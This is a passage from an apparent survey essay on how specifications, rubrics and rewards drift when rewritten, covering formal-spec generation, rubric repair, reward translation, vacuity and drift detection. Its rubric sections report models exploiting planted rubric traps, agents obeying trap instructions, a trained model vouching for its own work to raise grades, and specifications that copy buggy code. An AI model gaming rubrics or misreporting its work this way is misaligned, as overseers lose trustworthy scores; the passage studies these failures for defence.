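In the compiler project, a person already knew what the theorem should say. Often no formal statement exists, and the model has to write one from an English requirement and a program that may not meet it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, using 1,403 C programs from programming contests, 903 of them incorrect. They gave three models the requirement and the code without saying whether the code was correct. A verifier then tried to prove that each program satisfied its new specification.

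These are the results for the incorrect programs.

| Specification | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: it matches the requirement, and the program fails | 222 (25%) | 235 (26%) | 219 (24%) |
| Wrong: the program fails, but the specification does not match the requirement | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Weak: the program passes because the specification allows too much | 35 | 6 | 33 |
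| Misled: the program passes because the specification describes the faulty behaviour | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Not classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

The researchers classified the specifications automatically by running up to 40 test cases to check whether each specification rejected wrong outputs and accepted correct ones. These classifications agreed only moderately with human analysis. Many of GPT-5.5's specifications were too complex for the method to classify, so its true rate could be higher. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning modes, which may have lowered all the scores.

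A faithful specification must fail every incorrect program, so it is an error whenever one passes. The user sees only that a program passed, not whether it is correct. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 73 of the 500 correct programs and 83 of the 903 incorrect ones passed, so more than half of the programs that passed were incorrect. With GPT-5.5's specifications, 126 correct programs and 33 incorrect ones passed, so about one in five was incorrect. A failure is also hard to interpret, because the verifier may be unable to complete the proof.

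This difficulty favours specifications that copy the code. One contest problem defines a growing diamond of cells recursively, where each diamond is the previous one plus all adjacent cells. When GPT-5.5 was given the requirement and a correct program, it wrote a recursive specification that the verifier could not prove. When it was given only the program, it copied the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1 from the code, and the verifier proved the specification immediately. Overall, specifications for correct programs verified more often when the models were not given the requirement (23%) than when they were (18%). A search that keeps any specification that verifies will therefore tend to select descriptions of the code, including its bugs.

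Wang, Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this with a two-stage workflow called RULER. The model first uses the requirement alone to determine what a correct program should accept and return. It then receives the code and writes the full specification. In a version with refinement, the model also revises the specification using the verifier's output, and a model acting as judge can stop the revisions even if the program still fails.

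Across the three models, the two stages alone raised the number of correct specifications for incorrect programs only from 676 to 680, out of 2,709 attempts. Refinement raised it to 799 by repairing syntax. Among specifications with valid syntax, the share classified as correct fell from 45% to 43% for GPT-5.4-mini, from 32% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 43% to 38% for DeepSeek.

Some of the meaning seems to be lost when the model translates a requirement it has understood into a formal specification. In the main test, GPT-5.5's formal specifications accepted only 25% of the correct programs and 4% of the incorrect ones. On a subset of the programs, GPT-5.5 also used HoarePrompt, a method that reasons about code in plain English, and accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6% of the incorrect ones.

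### Tracing each failure to a requirement

VeriSpecGen, the system in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, starts from the text and keeps a record of which requirement each test came from. It works as follows:

1. A language model splits the description into atomic requirements, each stating one testable property.
2. The model writes tests for each requirement, including valid cases, invalid inputs and wrong outputs. A map links every test to its requirement.
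3. The model writes a specification in Lean, with separate clauses for separate requirements, and Lean tries to settle whether it handles each test correctly.
4. If a test fails, the map identifies the requirement, and the model repairs the corresponding clause.
5. Once every test passes, the model writes new tests designed to break the specification. Any failure leads to another repair.

In the paper's example, the task is to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for ties. For the list [1, 2], the rule makes 2 the right answer, but the first specification also accepted other answers. The failed test pointed to the rule for ties, so the model could leave the clauses about frequency and empty lists unchanged.

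The next table gives scores on a benchmark whose own tests VeriSpecGen was never given. All the procedures that included revision had the same limits on revisions and tests.

| Procedure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.0% | 29.3% |
| Revision by the model's own judgement | 72.2% | 27.0% |
| Revision from tests, without tracing failures to requirements | 73.8% | 20.9% |
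| VeriSpecGen without the final attacks | 81.0% | 48.9% |
| VeriSpecGen | 86.6% | 50.3% |

Tests alone made the weaker model's specifications worse, probably because it could not identify which part of the specification a failure concerned. Relying on its own judgement did not help either. Model judges can also miss defects in other models' work. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, had a model translate thousands of specifications between formal languages and used a model to check that each translation was faithful. When people inspected a random sample, they still found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy, either because content had been lost in translation or because the human-written originals were incomplete.

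VeriSpecGen does not guarantee that a repair changes only one clause. It prompts the model to preserve the rest and then reruns all the tests in Lean, so damage to another clause can go undetected if no test covers it. A language model also wrote the program that produces the expected outputs, so a misreading of the description could affect both the tests and the specification.

Where Lean cannot settle a test, VeriSpecGen asks a model to judge it. Such cases may be common. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to prove that each of 164 expert-written Rocq specifications accepted all its valid test cases. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded for only 30% of the specifications, so a failed proof is weak evidence that a specification is wrong.

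### Rewarding specifications for what they reject

In *SpecRL*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to write stronger specifications for existing programs. A verifier accepts the specification "true" for any program, so the reward cannot depend on verification alone. The software also runs each program on sample inputs and alters the outputs to create input-output pairs that the program could never produce. The more of these pairs a specification rejects, the higher its reward.

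For example, a program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], it returns 5, and the altered outputs are 14, 100 and 3. For an empty list, the altered output is 99. A specification that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element of a non-empty list rejects one of the four altered input-output pairs. If it also requires the result to be in that list, it rejects three.

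The full reward is

0.05 (readable code) + 0.15 (it compiles) + 0.30 (it verifies) + 0.50 × (share of impossible pairs rejected).

Each part counts only if the previous ones succeed. Under this formula alone, the specification "true" would score 0.50 because it verifies, while a meaningful attempt that fails verification scores at most 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero for trivial specifications, and they do the same if the model changes the program or inserts unproved assumptions.

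In a test on programs from a different dataset, a model with 7 billion parameters made eight attempts at each. Training raised the share of programs with a verified specification from 11.2% to 16.8%, and the share of impossible pairs rejected from 21.4% to 27.0%. A smaller model trained without the reward for verification rejected more pairs than it did with the full reward, but its specifications verified less often than before training.

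Huang and colleagues state that their measure compares a specification with the program and does not infer any intent missing from the code. Suppose a faulty program returns the first element of a list instead of the largest. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the right answer, 5, would count as an impossible output, and the model could earn reward for a specification that rejects it. SpecRL would then be training the model to write what Wang, Chen and colleagues call misled specifications.

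### A rubric with a trap in it

Written instructions have no verifier, so people or other models must judge whether a rewrite is faithful. In *Specification Self-Correction*, Gallego (2025) has a model repair a flawed rubric. The model answers a task under the rubric, criticises its answer using the same rubric, rewrites the rubric, and answers again under the new version. Gallego argues that this works because having to justify a bad answer exposes the difference between what the rubric rewards and its apparent purpose.

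In the main experiment, Gallego took rubrics for creative writing and added a block of fake evaluation code under which using a certain word, such as "exorbitant", would earn a perfect score. Five models each did 48 tasks. On average, 59% of first answers contained the word, but only about 3% did after the models had rewritten the rubric. Telling models not to exploit the rubric left the rate at about 42%. A separate model scored the answers against the original rubric, without the fake code, and their quality stayed the same or improved.

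Two coding agents then worked under instruction files with a similar trap, such as a note that the benchmark measured whether every text ended with a question. They fell for it in 63% and 75% of trials before the rewrite and in none after it, though each agent had only eight trials.

The model is not told which part of the rubric is flawed, or even that there is a flaw. In the creative tasks, it is prompted only for a version of the rubric "for further usage with other LLMs". The trap in the paper's sample is labelled "INTERNAL, do NOT release this", so a model might leave it out just to obey the label. At least one agent did recognise a trap as a problem, noting in its critique that it had added two exclamation marks the user had not requested. But Gallego did not test models that rewrote the rubric without first writing and criticising a response, so it is unclear how much those steps contribute.

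Gallego acknowledges that the traps were also easy to spot because they were arbitrary and unrelated to the task. Real preferences can seem arbitrary too. A company might really want every text to end with a question, and "Take a cup to desk 3 at least once a week" could seem arbitrary to a model that does not know who sits there. A model that deletes whatever seems out of place would remove these rules, and the resulting drop in the rate of "hacking" would be mistaken for a success.

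### Revising rubrics for training

When a rubric serves as a reward, training searches for any gap in it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, look for gaps before training starts. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. One of their examples correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, while the rubric checks only the capital. A repair agent then revises the rubric. If s(y; R) is the share of criteria in rubric R that answer y meets, the software accepts the new rubric R′ only if

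s(y_attack; R′) < 1

and a reviewer confirms that the new rubric catches the defect and keeps the other valid criteria. The loop runs for at most seven rounds.

Across nine sets of comparisons with known preferences, the finished rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. This is good evidence that the attacks expose real gaps. But the numerical condition does not protect good answers. A criterion that no answer could meet would also lower the attack's score, so only the reviewer can stop the rubric from becoming too strict. A separate model does the grading, but the attacker, the reviewer, the repair agent and the judge of defects all use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they may miss the same problems.

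Other methods revise the rubric while the policy is learning. *DR Tulu* (2025) does this for agents that write research reports, because a fixed rubric cannot account for new evidence or behaviour. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), it keeps adding rules against exploits that appear during training. *MetaRubric* (2026) also adapts its rubric to the policy's answers, but it evaluates the results with three stronger judges on a separate test set.

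*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adds criteria when the current rubric cannot distinguish two answers. This keeps the reward informative, but a criterion can separate answers without reflecting anything the designer cares about. The prompt also tells the model to ignore faults a reader could not confirm from the instruction and answer alone, such as a citation to a paper that does not exist. That makes grading more reliable, but a rubric that grows this way will gain criteria about visible features and none about whether the answer's claims are true.

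Generated rubrics can reward answers that claim more than the evidence supports. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tested eleven rubric generators on cases with a certificate, a fixed limit on what an answer may claim. Depending on the generator, the grading favored an answer that violated the certificate over an honest one in 8–26% of cases. This never happened in 45 trials with rubrics faithful to the certificate, although the paper leaves open whether all its labels are right.

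### Small edits, repeated

Frequent revision also risks compounding errors, because each version starts from the last. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that when language models repeatedly translated news articles, small changes in wording and facts could accumulate and move the text progressively further from the original.

The kind of damage depends on the model. According to *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), deleted content accounted for 70–73% of the damage from repeated editing by GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. The newer models mostly altered content instead. In a rubric, altered criteria are harder to catch than missing ones because counting the criteria won't reveal them.

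Changing a single word can change what a specification means. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent fits only the first claim. The second claim is logically stronger, since anything that is exactly 1.5 percent is also roughly 1.5 percent. As a grading criterion, it would fail answers that the designer meant to accept. The paper also raises the possibility that an editor notices such a change and rewrites the surrounding passage to match instead of undoing it. The document would then be consistent, and a reader without the original would have little reason to suspect that its meaning had changed.

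### The rewriter's conflict of interest

When the rubric is fixed, a higher score means that the answer meets more of the criteria. But if the same model chooses both the answer and the rubric, it can get a perfect score by choosing a rubric that every answer satisfies, and we can't learn anything about the answer from that score. Claude had this kind of control in the compiler project, where it could finish the proof by improving its argument or by changing the theorem.

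Training can favour easy criteria even if the model has no intention to deceive. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) trains a model to write a rubric, answer the question, and earn reward for following its own rubric. The paper warns that the model could learn to write a few trivial criteria, so it also rewards the answer for meeting a separate "golden" rubric that the model does not write.

A model can also influence its grade without changing the rubric. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a model that learned to vouch for its own work after being trained with a rubric-based reward. Of its 541 answers to an instruction-following test, 56 explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one before training. Its average score on that test fell from 77.0 to 73.8. When an instruction sets a length limit, the paper's own method counts the words with a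 program, so claims in the answer can't change the result.

Using different models for rewriting and judging removes the direct incentive, but the models can still make the same mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random during training so the policy cannot rely on any one of them. It also cites an earlier study that documented rubric hacking as a divergence between the training judge and a stronger judge. A fault that both judges miss would not show up as a divergence.

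Specification Self-Correction shows the conflict most plainly, since the model rewrites the rubric for its own next answer. Gallego notes that the mechanism is nearly identical to one in earlier experiments, where models reflected on their attempts and found better ways to exploit a rubric. The designer can at least intervene before that next answer. One corrected rubric can serve many tasks of the same type, so a person could check it against the original once, before any model uses it.

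## Where do the soundness proofs stop?

AutoSpec, SpecRepair and potential-based shaping come with theorems, which most language-model rewrites lack. Each theorem relates a new specification to an old one. But the designer cares about how the trained system behaves, and several other steps separate what the designer wants from that behaviour.

| Link | What supports it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
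| Intent to specification | The designer's judgement of examples | The robot never serves desk 3 |
| Old specification to new | A theorem | The rewrite forbids something the designer wanted |
| Predicates to raw states | An assumption that the labels are right | A sensor misses the methane |
| Model to real environment | An assumption, which software can sometimes monitor | High water and methane occur together |
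| Specification to reward | A theorem, for some kinds of formula | The agent prefers a quick, risky route |
| Reward to learned policy | Measured success rates | Training ends with a poor policy |

### Labels and models

The theorems take the meaning of each predicate as given. In the shielding method of Georgescu and colleagues, the shield receives only the values that labelling functions assign to variables such as "methane" and "pump". If a sensor misses the methane, the shield lets the pump run, and the software still evaluates the formula as true. Even if a labelling function is wrong at only one step in 1,000, a run of 500 steps has a 39% chance of containing at least one error, assuming the errors are independent.

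AutoSpec, by Ambadkar and colleagues, also rewrites the labelling function. When it shrinks a goal region, it keeps the graph the same and changes only which states count as the goal. A designer who compares "achieve b" before and after will see the same words, although b now covers fewer states.

The strengthening theorem holds in any environment, but AutoSpec's success rates were measured in a simulator. A shield's guarantee holds only while its assumptions do. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes will arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the specification allows the system to serve none of them. SpecRepair responds to a violated assumption by pausing the agent and repairing the specification, but a mine can keep filling with water during the pause.

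### From a formula to a reward

Most learning algorithms maximise a reward, so software has to translate the formula into one. The translation preserves optimality if every policy that is best under the reward also has the highest possible chance of satisfying the formula. The learner does not know the transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead to each next state), so the translation has to preserve optimality whatever they are. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward can do this in general, even for "eventually reach the goal".

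Suppose a robot has to reach its dock. It can jump a gap, which gets it there at once 90% of the time and otherwise leaves it stranded. Or it can wait for a lift, which arrives with probability q at each step and always takes it to the dock. Waiting is the best policy for "eventually at the dock", because the lift is certain to come eventually. If the robot instead gets a reward of 1 for arriving, with discount factor γ, the expected return is 0.9 for jumping and q / (1 − γ(1 − q)) for waiting.

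| Chance of the lift per step | Discount factor | Return from jumping | Return from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 0.50 |

Raising the discount factor solves the problem for one lift, but a slower lift brings it back. The theorem also covers rewards that depend on the whole history of a run, and the same argument works for safety formulas such as "never leave the safe area". Some published translations have been proved correct when the discount factor is close enough to 1, but Alur and colleagues point out that how close it has to be depends on the unknown probabilities.

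The long-run average reward per step works better. If the robot gets 1 at every step after it reaches the dock, any run that reaches the dock has an average of 1, however late it arrives. A similar reward works for safety. It is harder to find a reward for tasks that require something to happen infinitely often. Suppose the robot must visit its charger infinitely often (□◇charger) and earns 1 for each step there. A robot that visits every thousandth step without fail averages 0.001. Another robot has a 90% chance of sitting at the charger forever and a 10% chance of breaking down first. It scores 0.9 on average over runs, although it is less likely to satisfy the formula. Alur and colleagues proved that every finite-memory reward that depends only on the formula's predicates has this problem in some environment.

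They left open whether a reward could succeed by also using the states and actions of the particular environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proved that it can. Every formula of linear temporal logic has an average reward with finite memory that preserves optimality, and it can be constructed without knowing the transition probabilities. The memory is essential. If a car must visit a petrol station exactly once, for example, a reward without memory gives the same average to a car that stops once and then drives on forever as to a car that never stops, because a single visit doesn't change the average over an infinite run.

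### What samples can guarantee

Even an exact translation does not establish how much training is enough. The usual standard is a PAC (probably approximately correct) guarantee, under which a stated number of samples yields a nearly optimal policy with high probability. That number may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the transition probabilities.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use two environments to show why this fails for "eventually reach the goal". In both, the agent has two buttons. One leads to the goal with probability p per press, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The environments differ only in which button is which, so until something happens the agent can only guess. To be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both,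 it needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For 90% confidence, that is about 1,600 presses if p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p is unknown and could be smaller still, no fixed number is enough.

Yang and colleagues proved that a formula has a PAC guarantee exactly when it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps always settles whether a run satisfies it. This excludes "eventually" and "always". Alur and colleagues independently proved that safety formulas have no PAC guarantee. An action that never fails and one that fails once in a million steps will probably look identical in 1,000 trials, but an agent that repeats the unreliable one forever is certain to fail. Discounted rewards avoid this difficulty because they give the distant future very little weight.

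These are worst-case results. In tests by Yang and colleagues, existing algorithms did learn such tasks, but they needed more samples as p got smaller.

A deadline makes "eventually" finitary, and training software usually imposes one anyway. Yang and colleagues list SpectRL among the languages to which their theorem does not apply, although "achieve b" is finitary by their definition only if runs have a time limit. A deadline also makes the task stricter, which can change the best policy. If the robot has 1,000 steps to reach its dock, a lift with a 0.001 chance of arriving at each step comes in time in only 63% of runs, so jumping becomes the better choice. Jumping strands the robot in one run out of ten, whereas without the deadline it could always have completed the task by waiting.

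Recent work gives up the fixed number of samples instead. A PAC guarantee is possible if the learner knows the smallest transition probability, and the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) guesses that probability. At stage k, it assumes the probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and aims for an error of at most 1/2ᵏ, with a failure probability of at most 1/2ᵏ. Eventually the guess is low enough and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policies and the rest. The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail and every policy after some stage is exactly optimal. But that stage depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so the learner cannot tell when it has reached it.

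*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents a learner that converges to optimal policies without estimating the transition probabilities. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, it stores on the order of 10,000 numbers, against 10 million for a full model. On standard benchmarks, one version found the optimal value every time with far fewer samples than the best earlier method. The proof requires an environment in which no policy can keep a run going forever. Any environment can be reduced to this form, but the reduction requires knowing which transitions are possible.

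Chang and Bansal call a guarantee in the limit "close to the best one can hope for", but such a guarantee doesn't determine when to stop training. Their algorithm, as printed, stops after a run that changes no estimate by more than a threshold. All estimates outside the target start at zero, so if the first run misses the target, no estimate changes and training ends.

Another class of formulas, such as "visit the dock infinitely often", escapes because their truth does not depend on how a run begins. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, translate such formulas into average rewards and prove that learning converges if the agent can get from any state to any other. They note that putting "eventually" in front of any satisfiable formula brings it into this class. But this weakens the formula, sometimes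 drastically. For example, "never break a cup" becomes "at some point, stop breaking cups".

A designer can also test the finished policy against the formula, regardless of which reward was used to train it. Alur and colleagues consider this independent check one of the main advantages of logical specifications. If 1,000 test runs of fixed length include no violations, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, assuming the labels are right and the real environment matches the test.

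### Satisfying a formula without doing the task

Even a perfect score on the formula can be worthless. Suppose the office robot's specification is

□(holding → ◇delivered),

so that whenever the robot holds a cup, it eventually delivers it. A robot that never leaves its charger satisfies this on every run. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction. *LASA* (2025), which concerns hardware properties written by language models, gives the standard definition: a system satisfies a formula vacuously if some part of the formula makes no difference to whether the system satisfies it.

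To test for this, software can replace "◇delivered" with "false". The formula then becomes □¬holding, and if the robot satisfies that too, it met the original requirement without having to deliver anything. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) calls this fault antecedent failure and proposes the same kind of check. The check takes little computation, since testing every part of a formula requires at most about one ordinary check per part.

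Vacuity is a particular danger for rewriting. The formula □¬holding strengthens the original, and a robot can satisfy it every time by staying idle, so a method that required only a strengthening with a high success rate would accept it. AutoSpec avoids this because every SpectRL formula requires the agent to achieve something.

Some specifications contain parts that make no difference for any system. Maoz and Shalom (2020) found in *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* that such parts are common in published benchmarks. Their software can efficiently locate the cause. Synthesis software can also require the controller to have at least one run in which the condition arises. Linear temporal logic cannot express that requirement because its formulas state what must be true of every run.

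A controller can also succeed by making the environment break an assumption. Bloem and colleagues give this example, in which r is a request and g is a grant:

(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g).

¬r W g means that no request occurs before the next grant, or ever again if there is no grant. The environment has to keep making requests but may not repeat one before a grant, and the system has to grant each request at the next step. If the system never grants anything, the environment must either repeat a request too early or stop making requests. Either way it breaks an assumption, which makes the whole formula true. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, then injures one.

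One repair that Georgescu and colleagues suggest for their arbiter has the same fault. It replaces the assumption that the resource is always active with □((g₁ ∨ g₂) → a), meaning the resource is active whenever a process has access. They note that this keeps the specification realizable with every guarantee intact. But suppose a process requests access and the environment keeps the resource inactive forever. The guarantees then both require and forbid a grant, so the controller can satisfy the specification only by granting access to the inactive resource, which makes the new assumption false.

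GR(1) synthesis software partly fixes this by requiring the system to obey its step-by-step rules for at least as long as the environment obeys its own. This rules out the trick in the request example. The trick still works, though, if the system only has to grant each request eventually, because a delay breaks no rule at any particular step.

Restricting assumptions to variables that the environment controls is not always enough either. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) describe a robot that shares a six-cell maze with a moving obstacle. The specification requires the robot to keep visiting two corners, assuming that the obstacle keeps visiting the other two. This assumption mentions only the obstacle's position, yet a standard synthesis tool produced a robot that makes it false by parking in the obstacle's way forever.

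Their solution is to require that the environment can always still meet its recurring assumptions. If L is the set of runs the controller allows and A is the set of runs in which those assumptions hold, the condition is

prefixes(L) = prefixes(L ∩ A).

Every finite beginning of a run must therefore have some continuation in which the assumptions hold. With this condition, the robot waits for the obstacle to pass, and both reach their corners. The worst-case computing time grows at the same rate as for ordinary GR(1) synthesis. But the method relies on the environment to meet its assumptions when it can.

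*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) proposes an earlier check, which accepts an assumption only if the environment can meet it whatever the system does. This is safer but stricter. A robot can always block the way, so the check would reject the assumption about the obstacle even though a good controller exists.

### Rewriting more than once

A series of strengthenings is itself a strengthening. If φ₂ implies φ₁ and φ₁ implies φ₀, then φ₂ implies φ₀, so a hundred strengthenings in a row still permit nothing new. Weakenings compose in the same way, and so do potential-based bonuses, because the bonuses for Φ₁ and Φ₂ add up to the bonus for Φ₁ + Φ₂. But composition doesn't limit how far a series of strengthenings can move towards "false", or a series of weakenings towards "true".

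Mixtures do not compose, as a short example shows.

| Step | Specification | What the theorem for this step establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | a ∧ b | |
| Weaken | a | Every run that satisfies a ∧ b satisfies a |
| Strengthen | a ∧ ¬b | Every run that satisfies a ∧ ¬b satisfies a |

Both theorems are true, yet the final specification forbids every run that the original accepted. This could easily happen in practice. Let a be "reach desk 1" and b be "stay off the carpet". The robot cannot find a way around the carpet, so repair software drops b. The robot still succeeds too rarely. All its successful runs were on the carpet at their midpoint, so refinement software adds a waypoint there, and every run must then cross the carpet.

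One weakening and one strengthening can turn any specification φ into any other specification ψ. The weakening replaces φ with "φ or ψ", and the strengthening replaces that with ψ. A certificate that every step was a weakening or a strengthening therefore does not establish how the last version relates to the first.

Bounded loss has a similar problem. Suppose a rewrite passes if the best policy under the new reward loses at most 0.01 under the previous one.

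| Policy | Original reward | After one rewrite | After two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the cup | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave it in the kitchen | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

After the first rewrite, delivering the cup is still best, so nothing is lost. After the second, leaving the cup in the kitchen is best, which loses only 0.01 under the reward from the first rewrite. Both rewrites pass, but the robot now earns nothing under the original reward.

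A stricter test would require that no rewrite changes any policy's return by more than ε. These changes do add up in a predictable way. After n rewrites, no return has moved by more than nε. If π₀ is the best policy under the original reward R₀ and πₙ is the best under the last one, then

J_R₀(π₀) − J_R₀(πₙ) ≤ 2nε,

because the last reward may undervalue π₀ by nε and overvalue πₙ by the same amount. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01, the bound reaches 1 after 50 rewrites and no longer guarantees anything. A system that revises its rubric at every training step would get there in 50 steps. Random changes would partly cancel out, so the typical loss could be much smaller. But software that keeps whichever rewrite raises the success rate is not making random changes, and many of them may make the task easier in the same way.

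### What the proofs save

The strongest argument for these proofs is that they rule out classes of error that testing cannot. AutoSpec's world of 100 rooms has far more possible runs than anyone could sample, and a proof of strengthening covers them all, along with runs in environments that nobody has simulated. The designer doesn't have to look for bad behaviour that the new specification permits and the old one did not, and only has to check whether the new one forbids something they want. For AutoSpec, they can do this by reviewing a list of removed regions, added waypoints and excluded starting points. When a language model has rewritten a reward program, the designer has to look for both kinds of error.

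Potential-based shaping saves even more work, because it leaves the best policies unchanged whatever the potential is. Someone has to review the code that computes the bonus once, but nobody has to check each potential.

An exact theorem also makes mistakes easier to find. AutoSpec's soundness theorem is precise enough that a single counterexample, a run across a wet floor, refutes it for OrRefine.

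## How could silent drift be detected?

To detect silent drift, the software has to keep the original specification and compare the current one with it. When one rewrite dropped the rule keeping the robot off the carpet and the next required the robot to cross it, a theorem covered each step. Only comparing the last version with the first reveals that no run satisfies both. Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful because it shows which rewrite introduced a change.

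A log of the rewrites must include more than the specification's text. AutoSpec can shrink a goal region without changing the formula, so the log must also keep the old labelling function. For a reward, the log should include the discount factor and the rule for ending a run. For a rubric, it should include the model and prompt that do the grading. Software can then apply any two versions of the specification to the same run.

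### Finding runs on which two formulas disagree

For an old formula φ and a new one φ′, software can look for a trajectory that satisfies either of these:

φ ∧ ¬φ′, φ′ ∧ ¬φ.

One way to detect silent drift is to search for runs that satisfy the old formula but not the new one, and for runs that satisfy the new formula but not the old one. If there are none of the first kind, the new formula permits everything the old one did. If there are none of the second kind, it permits nothing the old one didn't. Otherwise the search produces a particular run, which a person can judge without reading either formula.

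To compare two formulas about finite runs, the software turns each into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and accepts or rejects it. It can then build a third automaton that accepts exactly the runs that one of the first two accepts and the other rejects. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) uses this method to compare candidate formulas. For each candidate, it collects runs that only this candidate accepts and runs that it rejects but another accepts.

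Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, measured how many such runs a person would have to judge. Their software keeps every formula, up to a certain size, that fits the answers so far. It then picks two and asks about a run that satisfies only one of them. For example, suppose one formula requires a robot to make a delivery at some point after every pickup, and another also forbids a second pickup in between. The run "pick up, pick up, deliver" satisfies only the first. Across 36 target formulas, the software needed an average of 6.2 questions beyond an initial ten, with up to 5.1 million candidates. When it considered only runs that were possible in a given environment, it needed 2.5.

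The teacher in these experiments was a program that always answered correctly, and the right formula was always among the candidates. A human designer will make mistakes, and the candidates may not include the right formula. But a rewrite involves only two formulas, so a single well-chosen run can show which is closer to what the designer meant. Searching only runs that can actually occur also avoids false alarms, such as flagging AutoSpec for removing a room nobody could enter.

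The assumptions and guarantees of a specification of the form A → G should be compared separately. The original mine pump specification accepts every run in which high water and methane coincide, because an assumption has failed. The methane-first repair accepts only some of those runs, and it accepts the same runs as the original in all other cases. The repaired specification is therefore stronger overall, and a search for newly permitted runs would find none, even though the repair weakened the rule about pumping out water. Comparing the guarantees alone reveals that the repaired ones now allow the pump to stay off when both hazards are present.

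This method finds any disagreement between two formulas, however rare, but it finds a change in the labels only if the software compares those too. Brizzio and colleagues' model counting can estimate how many runs a change affects, but not how much the designer cares about those runs.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Two reward functions can assign very different numbers and still rank every policy the same way, so subtracting one from the other is a poor test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that ignores potential-based shaping and positive scaling. It first converts each reward R to a standard form:

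C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If someone adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, the expectation changes by the opposite amount and the two cancel. The distance is then

D = √((1 − ρ)/2),

where ρ is the correlation between the two standardised rewards over a sample of transitions, called the coverage distribution. D is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

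The office robot in effect makes one choice among five outcomes, so EPIC reduces to the correlation between two columns of rewards. If all five outcomes count equally, the desk-1-only rewrite is 0.32 from the old reward, and the rewrite that doesn't penalize breakage is 0.40 away. Doubling the reward gives a distance of 0. But if the sample comes from a half-trained robot that has never reached desk 2 or 3, the distance between the old reward and the desk-1-only reward is also 0, because the two are identical on the remaining three outcomes.

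Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this weakness. It matches the true reward of a maze task except near one remote state, where it gives a higher reward than the goal does. When distance was measured on transitions from a random policy, Mirage was only 0.017 from the true reward, closer than a learned reward (0.036) that trained agents almost as well as the true one did. But agents trained on Mirage did very badly, with an average return of −30.4 compared with −5.2 for the true reward. Measuring on a mixture of random and expert behaviour raised Mirage's distance to 0.397, because that mixture reached the remote state more often.

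EPIC also comes with a guarantee. If π_A and π_B are the best policies under rewards R_A and R_B, then

J_A(π_A) − J_A(π_B) ≤ 16K · ‖R_A‖ · D / (1 − γ).

‖R_A‖ is the typical size of the reward over the coverage distribution, and K measures how much that distribution under-represents what the two policies do. The bound can be very loose. Hungry Thirsty has 64 states and six actions, so with uniform coverage K could be as high as 64² × 6 = 24,576. With a discount factor of 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100 from the simple reward for fed steps, and the bound would fall below that only if the EPIC distance were under about four millionths. Coverage closer to what the policies do makes K much smaller, but finding those policies requires the training that EPIC is meant to avoid.

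*STARC* gives a stronger guarantee by taking the environment into account. It describes a family of distances that also ignore moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action. One way to standardise a reward is

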